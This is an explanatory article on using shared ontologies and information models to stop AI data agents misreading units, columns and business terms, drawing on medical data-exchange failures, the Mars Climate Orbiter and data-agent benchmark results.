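# Shared ontologies as a remedy for AI agents misreading data

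## Ontologies, data and how an agent can misread them

In computer science, an ontology is a formal, shared description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have proposed ontologies as a way for separately built programs to exchange information without misinterpreting it. A shared ontology is now also one proposed remedy for AI agents misreading data. These agents are language models that pursue a task over several steps by using tools such as database queries. An agent can write a query that runs without errors but returns a wrong answer because the agent misunderstood a column, a unit or a business term.

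### Two hospitals, one average

Two hospitals might each keep a table of blood tests with a column called glucose, where hospital A has the value 5.5 and hospital B has 99. Hospital A records glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), a count of molecules, and hospital B in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a weight. Converting between them requires the weight of a mole of glucose, which is 180.156 grams according to LOINC, a public catalogue of codes for laboratory tests. So 1 mmol/L is 180.156 mg per litre, or about 18 mg/dL. Since 5.5 × 18 = 99, the two blood samples have the same glucose concentration.

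Someone now asks an agent for the average glucose across both hospitals. The agent finds two columns with the same name and the same numeric type, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases that consist of tables:

```sql
SELECT AVG(glucose)
FROM (SELECT glucose FROM hospital_a
      UNION ALL
      SELECT glucose FROM hospital_b) AS results;
```

The database stacks the two columns, takes the mean and returns 52.25. The right answer is 5.5 mmol/L, or 99 mg/dL. The returned value is about half the true concentration if read as mg/dL, and more than nine times the true concentration if read as mmol/L. No error message appears, because both columns hold numbers and averaging them is valid SQL.

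Although the hospitals are invented, the task and the data problems are realistic. One sample task in *ART* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI agents, is to find a patient's average glucose over the last 24 hours. In *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, Shi, Prins and colleagues (2021) found that laboratories used different units for the same test in records from general practices in Flanders, and that some unit fields contained only "??" or "77". In a 2026 clinical study, *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, researchers encountered a third convention for glucose, mmol/L multiplied by ten. They took a recorded 45 to mean 4.5 mmol/L and converted it to 81 mg/dL. Skipped unit conversions are common enough in medical calculations that *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which evaluates language models on such calculations, has a separate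 error category for them.

### What a schema leaves out

The agent in the example had the schema of each database, which lists its tables, columns and data types. The schema showed that glucose was a decimal number but not what the number measured, because a schema doesn't include that unless someone adds it in a comment or a column name.

Large company databases widen the gap. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes schemas in which a column name such as STATUS appears in seven tables, with a different set of possible values in each. Its model of a bank's database has the reverse problem, with tables for CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY that are all versions of one concept, left behind by successive computer systems. Names are therefore weak evidence of whether two columns or tables mean the same thing. Schemas also leave out some concepts that analysts need. *AgentOnto*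 (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) counted 46 business concepts that a public set of retail analysis tasks required but the database schema did not capture.

Pan and colleagues use the term *silent semantic error* for a query that executes successfully but whose result has the wrong business meaning. More generally, the query returns a plausible answer to a different question from the one asked. The figure 52.25 is the correct mean of the numbers in these two columns, but nobody asked for that mean.

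Such errors are hard to find by the usual means. When a query fails, the database returns an error message that the agent can use to correct it. A silent semantic error produces no message, which is probably why *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) found that letting the model correct its own queries did not repair errors of this type. Testing against known answers catches only some of them because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, a wrong query can return the same rows as the right one on the test data and different rows elsewhere. If the test copy of the hospital data contained only hospital A's rows, the query above would pass.

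### Building a small ontology

An ontology for the two hospitals begins with *classes*, the kinds of things the data are about, such as Patient and GlucoseResult. Because the problem is the units, GlucoseResult has two subclasses, MolarResult for measurements in mmol/L and MassResult for measurements in mg/dL. Laboratory medicine already makes this distinction in LOINC, which has code 14749-6 for glucose in moles per volume and 2345-7 for glucose in mass per volume.

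Next come *properties*, which connect a thing to another thing or to a value. A property has a *domain*, the kind of thing it applies to, and a *range*, the kind of thing its value is. The property takenFrom links a glucose result to a patient, so its domain is GlucoseResult and its range is Patient. Two further properties hold the numbers, one for each unit. Last comes *disjointness*, a statement that nothing can belong to both of two classes; here, no single result is both molar and mass. Written out, the whole thing is short:

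```
MolarResult      subclass of     GlucoseResult
MassResult       subclass of     GlucoseResult
MolarResult      disjoint with   MassResult

takenFrom        domain          GlucoseResult
takenFrom        range           Patient
mmolPerLitre     domain          MolarResult
mmolPerLitre     range           decimal number
mgPerDecilitre   domain          MassResult
mgPerDecilitre   range           decimal number
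```

Every line is a *triple*, a statement of the form subject, property, object. Triples are the unit of RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a standard for describing things on the web. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), from the web standards consortium W3C, defines a graph as a set of triples, in which the object of one can be the subject of another. The data take the same form as the ontology, so "result1 mmolPerLitre 5.5" is also a triple. Data stored as triples, usually with an ontology to describe them, make up a *knowledge graph*.

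RDF comes with a small vocabulary for classes, subclasses, domains and ranges. Stating that two classes are disjoint requires OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which adds richer logical statements, or *axioms*. SPARQL is the query language for triples, as SQL is for tables. A SPARQL query is a triple with gaps, and the answer is whatever fills them. The pattern `?result mmolPerLitre ?value` finds every result that has a value in mmol/L, together with that value. The current SPARQL standard dates from 2013, and W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is a draft of its successor.

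The small ontology still lacks the conversion factor, 18. The factor belongs with GlucoseResult rather than with the two units, because it depends on the substance. Shi and colleagues give 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, on an international kidney-disease cohort, reports up to six different units for creatinine. OWL has no multiplication in its core language, so the builder records the factor as data and leaves a program to apply it.

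*Surprising Effectiveness of Self-Demonstrations in Enhancing Schema-Ontology Mapping with LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset on wellbores in which one column holds the depth at the top of a core sample and another holds the unit of length. The correct query had to convert every depth to metres. The ontology did not include this requirement, so the language model could not write the correct query, even though it had picked the right column.

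The finished ontology records the difference in units in a form that people and programs can both use. An agent could still make the original mistake, because none of the axioms forbids fetching both number properties and averaging them. Disjointness rules out a result that is both molar and mass, but not a careless sum over two different results.

### One missing fact, read two ways

Suppose a third record arrives containing only the triple "result3 mmolPerLitre 6.1". Nobody has stated that result3 is a MolarResult, although the domain of mmolPerLitre is MolarResult.

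RDF and OWL use an *open-world* reading, in which anything unstated is unknown, so the gap is not an error. A *reasoner*, a program that works out what follows from an ontology and its data, uses the domain to fill the gap and adds the triple "result3 is a MolarResult". The RDF primer makes the same inference about a person: if Bob knows Alice, and the domain of "knows" is Person, then Bob is a person. In a *closed-world* reading, anything unstated is false, so result3 is not a MolarResult. Its value therefore violates the domain, and a program that checks the data reports an error.

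Each reading has a drawback. Suppose an import script mistakenly files hospital B's 99 under mmolPerLitre, with no class attached. Under the open-world reading, the reasoner derives the false conclusion that this is a molar result of 99 mmol/L. The closed-world reading flags the record, but it also flags result3, which is correct. If the script had also carried over the record's class, MassResult, both readings would have exposed the mistake, because the record would then belong to two disjoint classes.

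In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) use *contradiction* for a violation on both the open-world and closed-world readings, and *mismatch* for a violation on the closed-world reading only. Anyone who wants to use an ontology to find errors must decide how to handle mismatches, because OWL on its own would infer the missing class without reporting an error.

### What makes an ontology shared

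*A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) gives the definition that most of this literature builds on: "An ontology is an explicit specification of a conceptualization." Gruber used "conceptualization" to mean a simplified view of the objects and relations in some area of interest, adopted for a purpose. The hospital ontology specifies one such view. It has no way to record whether the patient had eaten before the test, which would be a serious omission for some purposes.

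In Gruber's account, an ontology is explicit in two ways. Each name comes with a written explanation of what it denotes, intended for people, and with formal axioms that constrain how it may be interpreted and used. The axioms narrow the possible interpretations but seldom leave just one. Ontolingua, the system Gruber built, translated only the axioms for other programs and passed the explanatory text along as documentation. A language model can use both the axioms and the text, which was once only for human readers.

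Programs share an ontology through what Gruber called *ontological commitment*. A program commits to an ontology if its observable behaviour is logically consistent with the ontology's definitions, however it stores its data. Hospital B can keep its mg/dL column, provided that whatever it sends out under the name mgPerDecilitre is in mg/dL. The commitment guarantees only consistency, so hospital B may still be unable to answer some questions phrased in the shared vocabulary. Gruber added in a footnote that it is really the programmers who make the commitment. He called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis and left open how groups of people come to agree on a conceptualization.

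### From glossary to OWL

An OWL ontology is the most formal of several ways to write down what data stand for. All of them can be called *information models*.

| Form | What it contains | What it might hold for glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Terms with definitions in prose | "Glucose: concentration of sugar in the blood" |
| Data dictionary | Terms tied to columns, with data types, units and permitted values | hospital_a.glucose: decimal, mmol/L |
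| Semantic layer | Definitions of measures, dimensions and joins, as a document or as running software | average_glucose: hospital A's values × 18, pooled with hospital B's, then the mean, in mg/dL |
| OWL ontology | Classes, properties and axioms that a reasoner can process | The triples above |

In the third row, a *measure* is a quantity to calculate, a *dimension* is something to group it by, such as hospital or month, and a *join* is the rule for connecting two tables.

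More formality lets a program do more of the checking, but it takes more work to build and maintain. For the glucose error, the second row would arguably have been enough, because an agent that reads "mmol/L" beside one column and "mg/dL" beside the other has the information it needs. The rows are only loosely ordered by formality. A semantic layer can define exactly how to compute an average but contain nothing that lets a program infer that a patient is not a test result. Authors also use these names differently. The "ontology" of Pan and colleagues consists of business entities with their relationships, definitions of metrics, and links to tables and columns, so it is closer to a semantic layer than to OWL.

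### Three jobs for an ontology

The simplest way to use an ontology is to put its definitions in the agent's prompt as text, which the agent reads before it writes a query. In the hospital case, the agent would see the two units and might multiply by 18 to convert between them, but nothing forces it to do so.

An agent can also query a database through an ontology. The agent phrases its request in the ontology's terms, for instance the mean of all glucose results in mg/dL, and separate software translates the request into SQL. The software uses *mappings*, rules that link data in a database to the ontology's terms. The mapping for hospital A would include the unit conversion, so the agent never handles the raw column. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether someone wrote the mapping correctly.

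Finally, a program can check a finished query against the ontology's axioms. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a query for the birth date of a city. If the ontology includes axioms that anything with a birth date is a person and that no city is a person, the query contradicts them, and the program can send it back to the agent. A query for the mmolPerLitre value of a MassResult would fail in the same way. A checker that tested only domains and disjointness would miss the average of 52.25. Catching that error would require an additional rule about combining units.

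In AgentOnto, the agent draws up a plan from the ontology, and a check compares the plan with the ontology's entities, metrics and mappings. Only a plan that passes becomes a database query. Instead of running a query, the agent can also ask the user what they meant or report that the available data cannot support the request.

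## Documented failures when systems exchanged data

Programs misread one another's data long before language models started querying databases, and investigators have studied several of these failures in detail. They came from three broad kinds of mismatch: format, structure and meaning.

A format mismatch occurs when two sources write the same value differently. D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues compared documents from 21 health-record systems and found 12 ways of writing a telephone number (*Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, 2014). *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (2026) reports that records across German university hospitals wrote the same unit as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL⁻¹".

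A structural mismatch occurs when systems store the same value in different places. One system that D'Amore and colleagues examined put the code for a vaccine among the diagnostic results instead of the immunisations. Whole databases can also differ this way. According to *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic*, the five major data models for US health records do not readily work together, so hospitals that chose different models had few ways to combine their data.

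Goh (1997) divided mismatches of meaning into three kinds in the doctoral thesis *Representing and reasoning about semantic conflicts in heterogeneous information systems*, and the division is still in use. In a *naming conflict*, sources use different names for one thing or one name for different things. In a *scaling conflict*, they report the same quantity in different units or currencies, as the two hospitals did with glucose. In a *confounding conflict*, two items seem to have the same meaning but don't. For example, two laboratories might both report "calcium, urine", one from a single sample and the other from all the urine a patient passed in 24 hours.

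### The Mars Climate Orbiter

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost contact with the Mars Climate Orbiter about four minutes after the spacecraft fired its main engine to enter orbit. The orbiter cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* (1999). Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built it, had supplied data in English units to navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who worked in metric units. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the error to a single file.

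The orbiter steadied itself with spinning flywheels, which built up momentum because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft. To slow the wheels, it fired small thrusters, and each firing also changed its path slightly. A program on the ground called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote the result to the Angular Momentum Desaturation file. The navigators' software used that file to estimate the trajectory.

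SM_FORCES wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. There were also 10 to 14 times as many firings as the navigators had expected. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its first closest approach. After the loss, they recalculated with corrected values and got 57 km, which was below the 80 km that engineers thought was the lowest altitude the craft could survive.

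The project had already agreed on a written Software Interface Specification, which defined the file's format and its unit, newton-seconds. The software on board the spacecraft used the right unit, but the ground software, SM_FORCES, did not, and so broke what Gruber calls its ontological commitment. The specification was correct and precise, but nobody had made sure that the file complied with it. The board saw no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and it concluded that the developers needed more training in using the specification.

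For the first four months of the flight, format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation made the same files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails telling them when the thrusters were firing. Within about a week of getting usable files in April 1999, they could see that the data understated the effect of the firings. They could not tell why, because their tracking measured motion only along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The team discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing formal problem reports. Engineers identified the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss.

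A shared ontology would probably not have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. An OWL version of the specification would have repeated the existing requirement that values be in newton-seconds, and a reasoner would have inferred that any bare number in that field was in newton-seconds. A rule that every value must carry its own unit might have helped more, because the navigation software could then have converted or rejected values in pound-force seconds. Even this rule would have failed if SM_FORCES had labeled its output "newton-seconds", as the specification required, while still calculating it in pound-force seconds.

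The spacecraft independently calculated the velocity change from each firing and sent the result to Earth. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the unit error, but the navigators did not learn that the figures existed until long after launch.

NASA called the unit error the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes, including understaffing, poor communication and a last course correction that the team discussed but had not prepared. A better data definition would have addressed none of these. For the Mars Polar Lander, which was then on its way to Mars, the board recommended an audit of all data passing between the two organisations for compliance with the existing specification, and did not ask for a new one.

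### Certified health-record systems

In health care, a check did exist. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals and doctors to use certified electronic health-record systems, and it had spent $21 billion on these incentives by the time D'Amore and colleagues wrote. From 2014, the programme's second stage required the systems to exchange patient summaries in a standard form, the Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture. The standard prescribes a document's layout and vocabularies, such as LOINC for laboratory tests and RxNorm for drugs, so much of a shared information model was in place.

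D'Amore and colleagues collected 91 sample documents about fictional patients from 21 systems, 17 of which were certified by the end of the study. They chose one document from each system, usually the one with the most data, and inspected seven areas by hand, including allergies, medications and test results. They recorded 615 errors and variations, about 29 per document, even though they counted each problem only once per area of a document. The largest group, 161 observations, involved optional items that some systems filled in and others omitted. Another 142 were missing or misused codes. In one document, the RxNorm code meant penicillin while the text beside it said codeine, so a doctor reading the text and a program reading the code would have identified different drugs.

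Systems had to pass an official validator to win certification. The validator found no errors in ten of the 21 documents, but it tested only their structure and did not check whether their codes were correct. The researchers also scored the documents with a tool that one of them had written, which did check codes and units. The scores averaged 63%, ranged from 23% to 100%, and did not correlate with the validator's results. Several vendors told the researchers that they had concentrated on passing the validator, which suggests that enforcement works on whatever the test covers.

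Better enforcement would have caught many of the errors. A program can look up each code, reject codes that don't exist, and compare the official name with the text, which would have exposed the penicillin entry. But D'Amore and colleagues also recorded variation that broke no rule. Two systems recorded that a patient should take a drug every day, but one gave the interval in hours and the other in days. Systems could also leave the dose and timing of a drug empty, so the recipient couldn't tell whether the sender lacked the information or had never programmed the system to export it. Validators can't enforce consistency in these cases because the standard didn't specify how to record them.

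The samples came from volunteers and contained no real patient data, and the authors expected real exchanges to be worse. The technology has also changed. By 2024, certified US systems had to support a newer interface built on FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, according to *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care*. In a national survey of US family physicians, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* (2025), fewer than a third said they often received outside information automatically across the types of data in the survey. Many who received it found it hard to locate or use. The survey doesn't distinguish misread data from poor screen design or missing connections, so it is weak evidence about misreading in particular.

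### Choosing a code for a laboratory test

LOINC has been available for much longer than the document standard. The Regenstrief Institute, a US non-profit, has maintained it since 1994, and users in more than 165 countries have adopted it, according to *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology*. A LOINC code combines six attributes of a test, including the substance measured, the type of sample and the period of observation. A common test can therefore have several plausible codes, and each laboratory has to choose among them.

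Manufacturers of laboratory instruments publish recommended codes for their tests to help laboratories choose. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared test catalogues from five US medical centres with the codes recommended by three manufacturers. The medical centres used a different code from the manufacturer's for 136 (41%) of the 331 tests that could be compared.

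Some of the differences would change how a reader interprets the result. Two centres coded urea nitrogen as mass per volume where the manufacturer's code meant moles per volume, the same distinction that separates the two glucose codes. Another centre used a code for a measured quantity where the manufacturer's code was for a yes-or-no result. Other mismatches were milder, such as a valid code that did not specify the method. The laboratory was not always at fault. One centre's code for calcium specified a 24-hour urine collection, which the instrument's maker could not have known about.

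The 41% also depends heavily on one centre, which accounts for 108 of the 136 mismatches. That centre had not supplied the exact models of its instruments, so the comparison there was less precise. At the other four, the codes differed for 28 of 132 tests, or 21%, and one of the four matched on all 29 of its tests. However, the researchers had picked centres with unusually good information technology, so ordinary laboratories may well do worse.

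Here laboratories had a shared vocabulary and a guide to using it, but for most tests they did not have to follow the guide. COVID-19 tests were an exception because the US health secretary had ordered laboratories to use a published list of codes for them. In the main results, 11 of 14 COVID-19 tests matched, compared with 184 of 317 other tests, though the discussion section gives 9 of 11 for COVID-19. The difference is consistent with enforcement helping, but 14 tests are too few to establish that. COVID-19 tests were also new, so laboratories had no old codes to replace. Cholan and colleagues concluded that providing the recommended codes "was not sufficient" to make laboratory data interoperable.

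### When the right code is not enough

Two laboratories can choose the same correct code and still report numbers that are not directly comparable. Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, created the same fictional patient at a medical centre in Nebraska and a children's hospital in Texas. At each site, they entered results for nine laboratory tests and sent them to the other site. The values were averages from a quality programme in which many laboratories test portions of one specimen, so any difference came from the instruments, not the patient.

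Six of the tests gave strikingly different numbers or reference ranges. For three of these six, the hospitals used different LOINC codes, in one case because a hospital had kept a code that LOINC had withdrawn. For D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, they used the same code, 48065-7:

| Hospital | Result | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 278.721 ng/mL | below 500 |
| Texas | 0.368 mcg/mL | 0.00 to 0.50 |

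The units differ by a factor of 1,000, so an agent that averaged all results under this code would get about 139.5, which is wrong in either unit. After conversion, the Texas result is 368 ng/mL, still about a third higher than the Nebraska result. The code allowed both units and could not record which instrument was used. The difference in instruments explains the remaining gap.

Troponin, which doctors measure to detect heart damage, is a more dangerous example. The Nebraska hospital reported 14 pg/mL with an upper limit of 21, and the Texas hospital reported 44.1 pg/mL with an upper limit of 45. Each result is normal at the hospital that produced it. But a doctor in Nebraska who judged the Texas result by the local limit would see a value more than twice that limit, and might treat the patient for a heart attack. The Texas hospital had used the LOINC code for the ordinary troponin test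 instead of the high-sensitivity one. If it had used the right code, the two results would have shared a code and a unit and looked more comparable than they were. This is Goh's confounding conflict, and correct coding would have made it harder to spot.

Both hospitals used LOINC, but it lacked a distinction that this use required. One proposal is to send an identifier for the measuring device along with the code. That would let a program recognise that two results are not comparable, but it wouldn't make them comparable. Results from another group of tests, the metabolic panel, did agree between the hospitals because the manufacturers had calibrated their instruments against a common material, which no information model can substitute for.

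Luu and colleagues also found that one of the two screens for viewing outside results left out the specimen type. A positive herpes test means something very different in spinal fluid than on the skin. US regulations require laboratories to report the specimen type where appropriate, but they apply only until the report reaches the first system that receives it, typically the hospital's own record system. They do not cover later transfers from that hospital to another.

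### Repairing units in pooled records

When data arrive with missing or wrong units, researchers can sometimes work out the correct ones. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) pools US patient records for research on the disease. Contributors can submit data in any of four data models, and N3C converts them all to a common model, OMOP. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* (Bradwell, 2022) describes an attempt to clean up N3C's measurement table, which held more than 3.1 billion records from 55 contributors. Even in the common model, 41% of contributors' records lacked units.

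The project selected 52 variables relevant to COVID-19, chose one unit for each, wrote conversion formulas and had clinicians review them. It then converted the values and removed any that fell outside an accepted range. When a contributor had left out the unit for all its results on a test, the project compared the distribution of those values with that of the pooled values from all contributors. If one hospital's unlabelled body weights are distributed like other hospitals' weights in kilograms, they are probably in kilograms too.

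The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of values at or below x in the first and second sets. A small D means the two sets have similar distributions. The project used this method to fill in units for 78.2% of the records that lacked them. It also harmonised 88.1% of the values for concepts without missing units. The inference needs many results from one source, so it would not help with a single unlabelled number.

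*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) analysed 6.34 billion laboratory results from cancer patients that already had LOINC codes. Both authors work for ConcertAI, the company that owns the database. Only 73.1% of the records had the correct unit for their code before automatic correction, and 99.7% did afterwards.

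The authors picked one correct unit for each code, so they counted a record with a harmless synonym as incorrect. About 7% of records had no unit. The 99.7% figure measures agreement with the same tables used to make the corrections. The authors compared the corrected values with the distribution of known good ones, but not with the laboratories' original reports.

Their software makes strong assumptions about which part of a record is wrong. If a record has the code for glucose by mass but the unit mmol/L, the software keeps the unit and changes the code, provided that the value is plausible for the new pair. If a result that should be in mg/dL arrives in g/dL, either someone left out the "m" or the value needs to be multiplied by 1,000. The software picks whichever explanation gives a plausible value. The hospital ontology in the previous section did not contain the plausible ranges that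 these checks use. With a range of 40 to 400 mg/dL for blood glucose, a program would flag 5.5 as probably being in another unit.

Even specialists in these codes make mistakes with them. The paper gives three different LOINC codes for blood glucose by mass, but one is the code for platelets and another is for the enzyme aspartate aminotransferase. These errors are probably in the write-up rather than the software. But all three codes are real, so a checker that only tested whether a code exists would accept them.

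The researchers at the German university hospitals point out that LOINC recommends a unit for each code but does not require one, so many of these records broke no LOINC rule. Requiring a unit from a fixed list when data is entered would prevent much of the later guesswork. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson consider this option but note that it depends on each hospital's software and working practices, which someone pooling the data doesn't control. N3C had some success with the gentler approach of reporting problems to the contributing sites, which then sent better data, according to N3C's guide for researchers, *Data Life Cycle*.

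## What AI agents get wrong when they query data

An ontology can prevent an agent's error only if the agent misread what some data or term meant. An agent that understands every column can still write a faulty formula or forget a filter. The share of errors that come from misread meaning therefore limits how much an ontology can help. Several research groups have sorted agents' errors into categories, but no category matches misread meaning exactly, so any figure for that share is an estimate.

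### The Data Agent Benchmark

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the Data Agent Benchmark, a set of questions designed to reflect how messy company data is. Four of the eleven authors work for Hasura PromptQL, which sells AI software for data analysis.

The group first spent about two months studying six enterprises that were building data agents, each in a different industry. Four difficulties recurred. The companies kept their data in several database systems, formatted the identifier of the same customer or product differently across them, stored answers inside free text, and asked questions that depended on knowledge outside the data. At one company, users wanted to know which deals were "at risk". No agent could have worked out from a schema that the company used this term for sales opportunities with a probability below 50%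 that were due to close within 30 days, and for accounts with billing issues or declining usage.

Because the companies' data were confidential, the researchers took public datasets and deliberately damaged them. In a dataset about books, they named the book identifier book_id in one database and purchase_id in another. In a dataset of US government contracts, they swapped look-alike characters such as 0 and O in the contract numbers, separately in each of two tables that the agent had to join. They also rewrote the contract amounts in many styles, so that $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M", in words, or as "$1,050,000 + $450,000". Elsewhere they deleted whole columns, such as a book's publication date, and had a language model work the values into prose. The benchmark has 104 questions over 17 datasets and four database systems. Of these questions, 73% require matching inconsistent identifiers,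 84% require extracting values from text, and 62% require domain knowledge.

Three agents made five attempts at each question. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. GPT-5.5 answered only 70% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. The scoring was lenient, since a response passed if it contained the right answer, even alongside wrong statements.

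Scores like these go out of date quickly. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) reran an older benchmark for building data pipelines, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5, and success at extracting and loading data rose from 37% to 96%. Models newer than the three that Ma and colleagues tested probably do better than 57%. The benchmark accepts outside submissions and received 29 in its first five months.

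### With and without descriptions

In the main test, each agent received a list of the databases' tables and columns with short explanations, and a file of hints that identified the damaged data and gave any special definitions. Together, these two documents amount to a modest information model. The researchers repeated the test without the hints, and then without either document, although the agents could still inspect the schemas.

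| Agent | Neither | Description only | Description and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 50% | 48% |

The description added one to seven percentage points. The hints then added four points for Gemini and took away one or two for the others, which could easily be chance. Agents without either document made three to nine more tool calls per attempt, so they probably recovered some of the missing information by exploring.

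Removing the hints had larger effects on some datasets than the averages show, in both directions. In a dataset of song sales, where the agent had to recognise that several records described the same song, GPT-5.5's success fell from 67% to 27% and Gemini's from 73% to 27%, though on only three questions. In a dataset on public works projects, GPT-5.5's success rose from 20% to 48% without the hints. Each hints file covered a whole dataset, and not every hint applied to every question. On one question about customer service, an agent read an irrelevant hint about damaged identifiers, decided that its correct answer must be wrong and replaced it. An accurate ontology could mislead an agent in the same way if most of it is irrelevant to the question.

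### Were the planning errors misreadings?

Two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts and defined a set of failure types, and GPT-5 then sorted 196 wrong answers into them. The agent had a sound plan but implemented it incorrectly in 57% of cases, had the wrong plan in 31%, and planned correctly but took the wrong data in 11%. Ma and colleagues report a combined 90% for the first two types, although the rounded shares add up to 88%. GPT-5.5 failed 43% of the time, so correcting every wrong choice of data would raise its score by only about five percentage points.

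However, some of the planning errors look like misreadings. One question asked which decade's books had the highest average rating. An agent averaged each book's ratings and then averaged the results, while the reference answer averages all the individual ratings. If one reader gives a book 5 and nine readers give another book 3, the agent's method gives 4.0 and the reference method gives 3.2. The researchers counted this as a wrong plan, but arguably the agent and the benchmark just used different definitions of "average rating", and the question did not specify one. A semantic layer that defined the measure would have removed the ambiguity. Other planning errors had nothing to do with meaning. One agent left out the condition that the books have a rating of exactly 5.0, and another retrieved only 200 reviews.

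An ontology might likewise prevent some implementation errors but not others. All three agents relied on search patterns to extract values from text, and the patterns often failed. One pattern took 1932 from a book's ISBN as its year of publication, when the book was published in 2004. Another looked for MALE and found it inside FEMALE. An ontology would not have caught the ISBN error, because 1932 is a valid year. But under GPT-5's instructions, badly matched identifiers also counted as implementation errors, and a mapping between the two sets of identifiers might prevent some of those.

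The 11% also comes from the main test, in which agents already had descriptions and hints. Fifteen of the 17 datasets had no more than six tables, so finding the right column was fairly easy. It would be harder in the bank database that Mishra and colleagues modelled, which has four overlapping tables for customers. The deliberate damage to text and identifiers also gave agents many more chances to make implementation errors. So misreadings may make up a larger share of errors in big company databases than they do here.

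GPT-5's sorting of the wrong answers was unreliable. When one of the researchers checked 30 cases, the human labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 67% and disagreed outright in 23%. A second model, GPT-5.4, classified 42% of the wrong answers as planning errors, 44% as implementation errors and 13% as using the wrong data. The split between planning and implementation is therefore uncertain, but both models put few answers in the wrong-data category.

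Better definitions might not help an agent that ignores what it reads. According to *Evals for Data Agents*, which includes notes on a talk by Shankar, agents often wrote a plan and kept to it after the data had contradicted it. Small mistakes also accumulate over long tasks. In *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 built data pipelines with many components. It scored 62% when each component received correct inputs, but 31% when one faulty component also invalidated everything that depended on it.

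### Errors of meaning in other tests

Several other studies found more errors of meaning. The most detailed, *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025), examined 4,602 incorrect SQL queries written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o within four systems for turning questions into SQL. The questions came from Spider and BIRD, two public benchmarks that pair questions about databases with reference queries written by people. Labelling the errors by hand took about 840 person-hours and produced 27 types in seven categories. One category, semantic errors, covers misinterpretations of the question or the schema. It made up 36.1% of the errors on BIRD and 17.7% on Spider, whose questions are easier.

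The 36.1% is a poor measure of misread data because it includes other kinds of error and omits some misreadings. About 40% of the semantic errors were queries that returned the wrong output, for example the highest popularity score when the question asked whose post had it. The researchers also classified some clear misreadings as "convention errors". One query joined a table of trading cards to a table of card sets on the column id, which identified a card in the first table and a set in the second. Another searched for "legal" in a column that contained only "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted".

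As a rough estimate from the published counts, a good information model could help with about 21% of the errors on BIRD (539 of 2,620), since it can record what each table is for, which values are permitted and which identifiers match. The systems chose the wrong table 212 times, searched for a value that the column could not hold 233 times, and compared unrelated columns 94 times. But 58 of the 94 bad comparisons came from one system, CHESS, which had a bug that removed the columns needed for joining tables before the schema reached the model. Another 35% of the errors were in queries so far from correct that the researchers could not classify them. The models are also old, and replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o reduced semantic errors by 49% to 80%.

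*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that errors are "heavily skewed" towards misunderstanding schemas and business logic. It relies partly on the finding that schema errors cause over 80% of execution failures. But an execution failure is a query that the database rejects, usually because the query names a column that doesn't exist. Schema errors were only 7.5% of all errors on BIRD, and most produced an error message, so few were silent semantic errors. Researchers also have no standard way to categorize errors. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) splits semantic errors into 31 subcategories, while Shen and colleagues use nine.

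Agents can make a mistake much like the trading-card one with company data. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes two tables that share an identifier column, which holds an account number in one and a service identifier in the other. A query that joins the tables on that column runs normally but can return plausible, meaningless rows. A single customer may have a billing number, a contract number and a network identifier, which are not interchangeable in a query. Ahmed gives no figures for how often agents confuse them.

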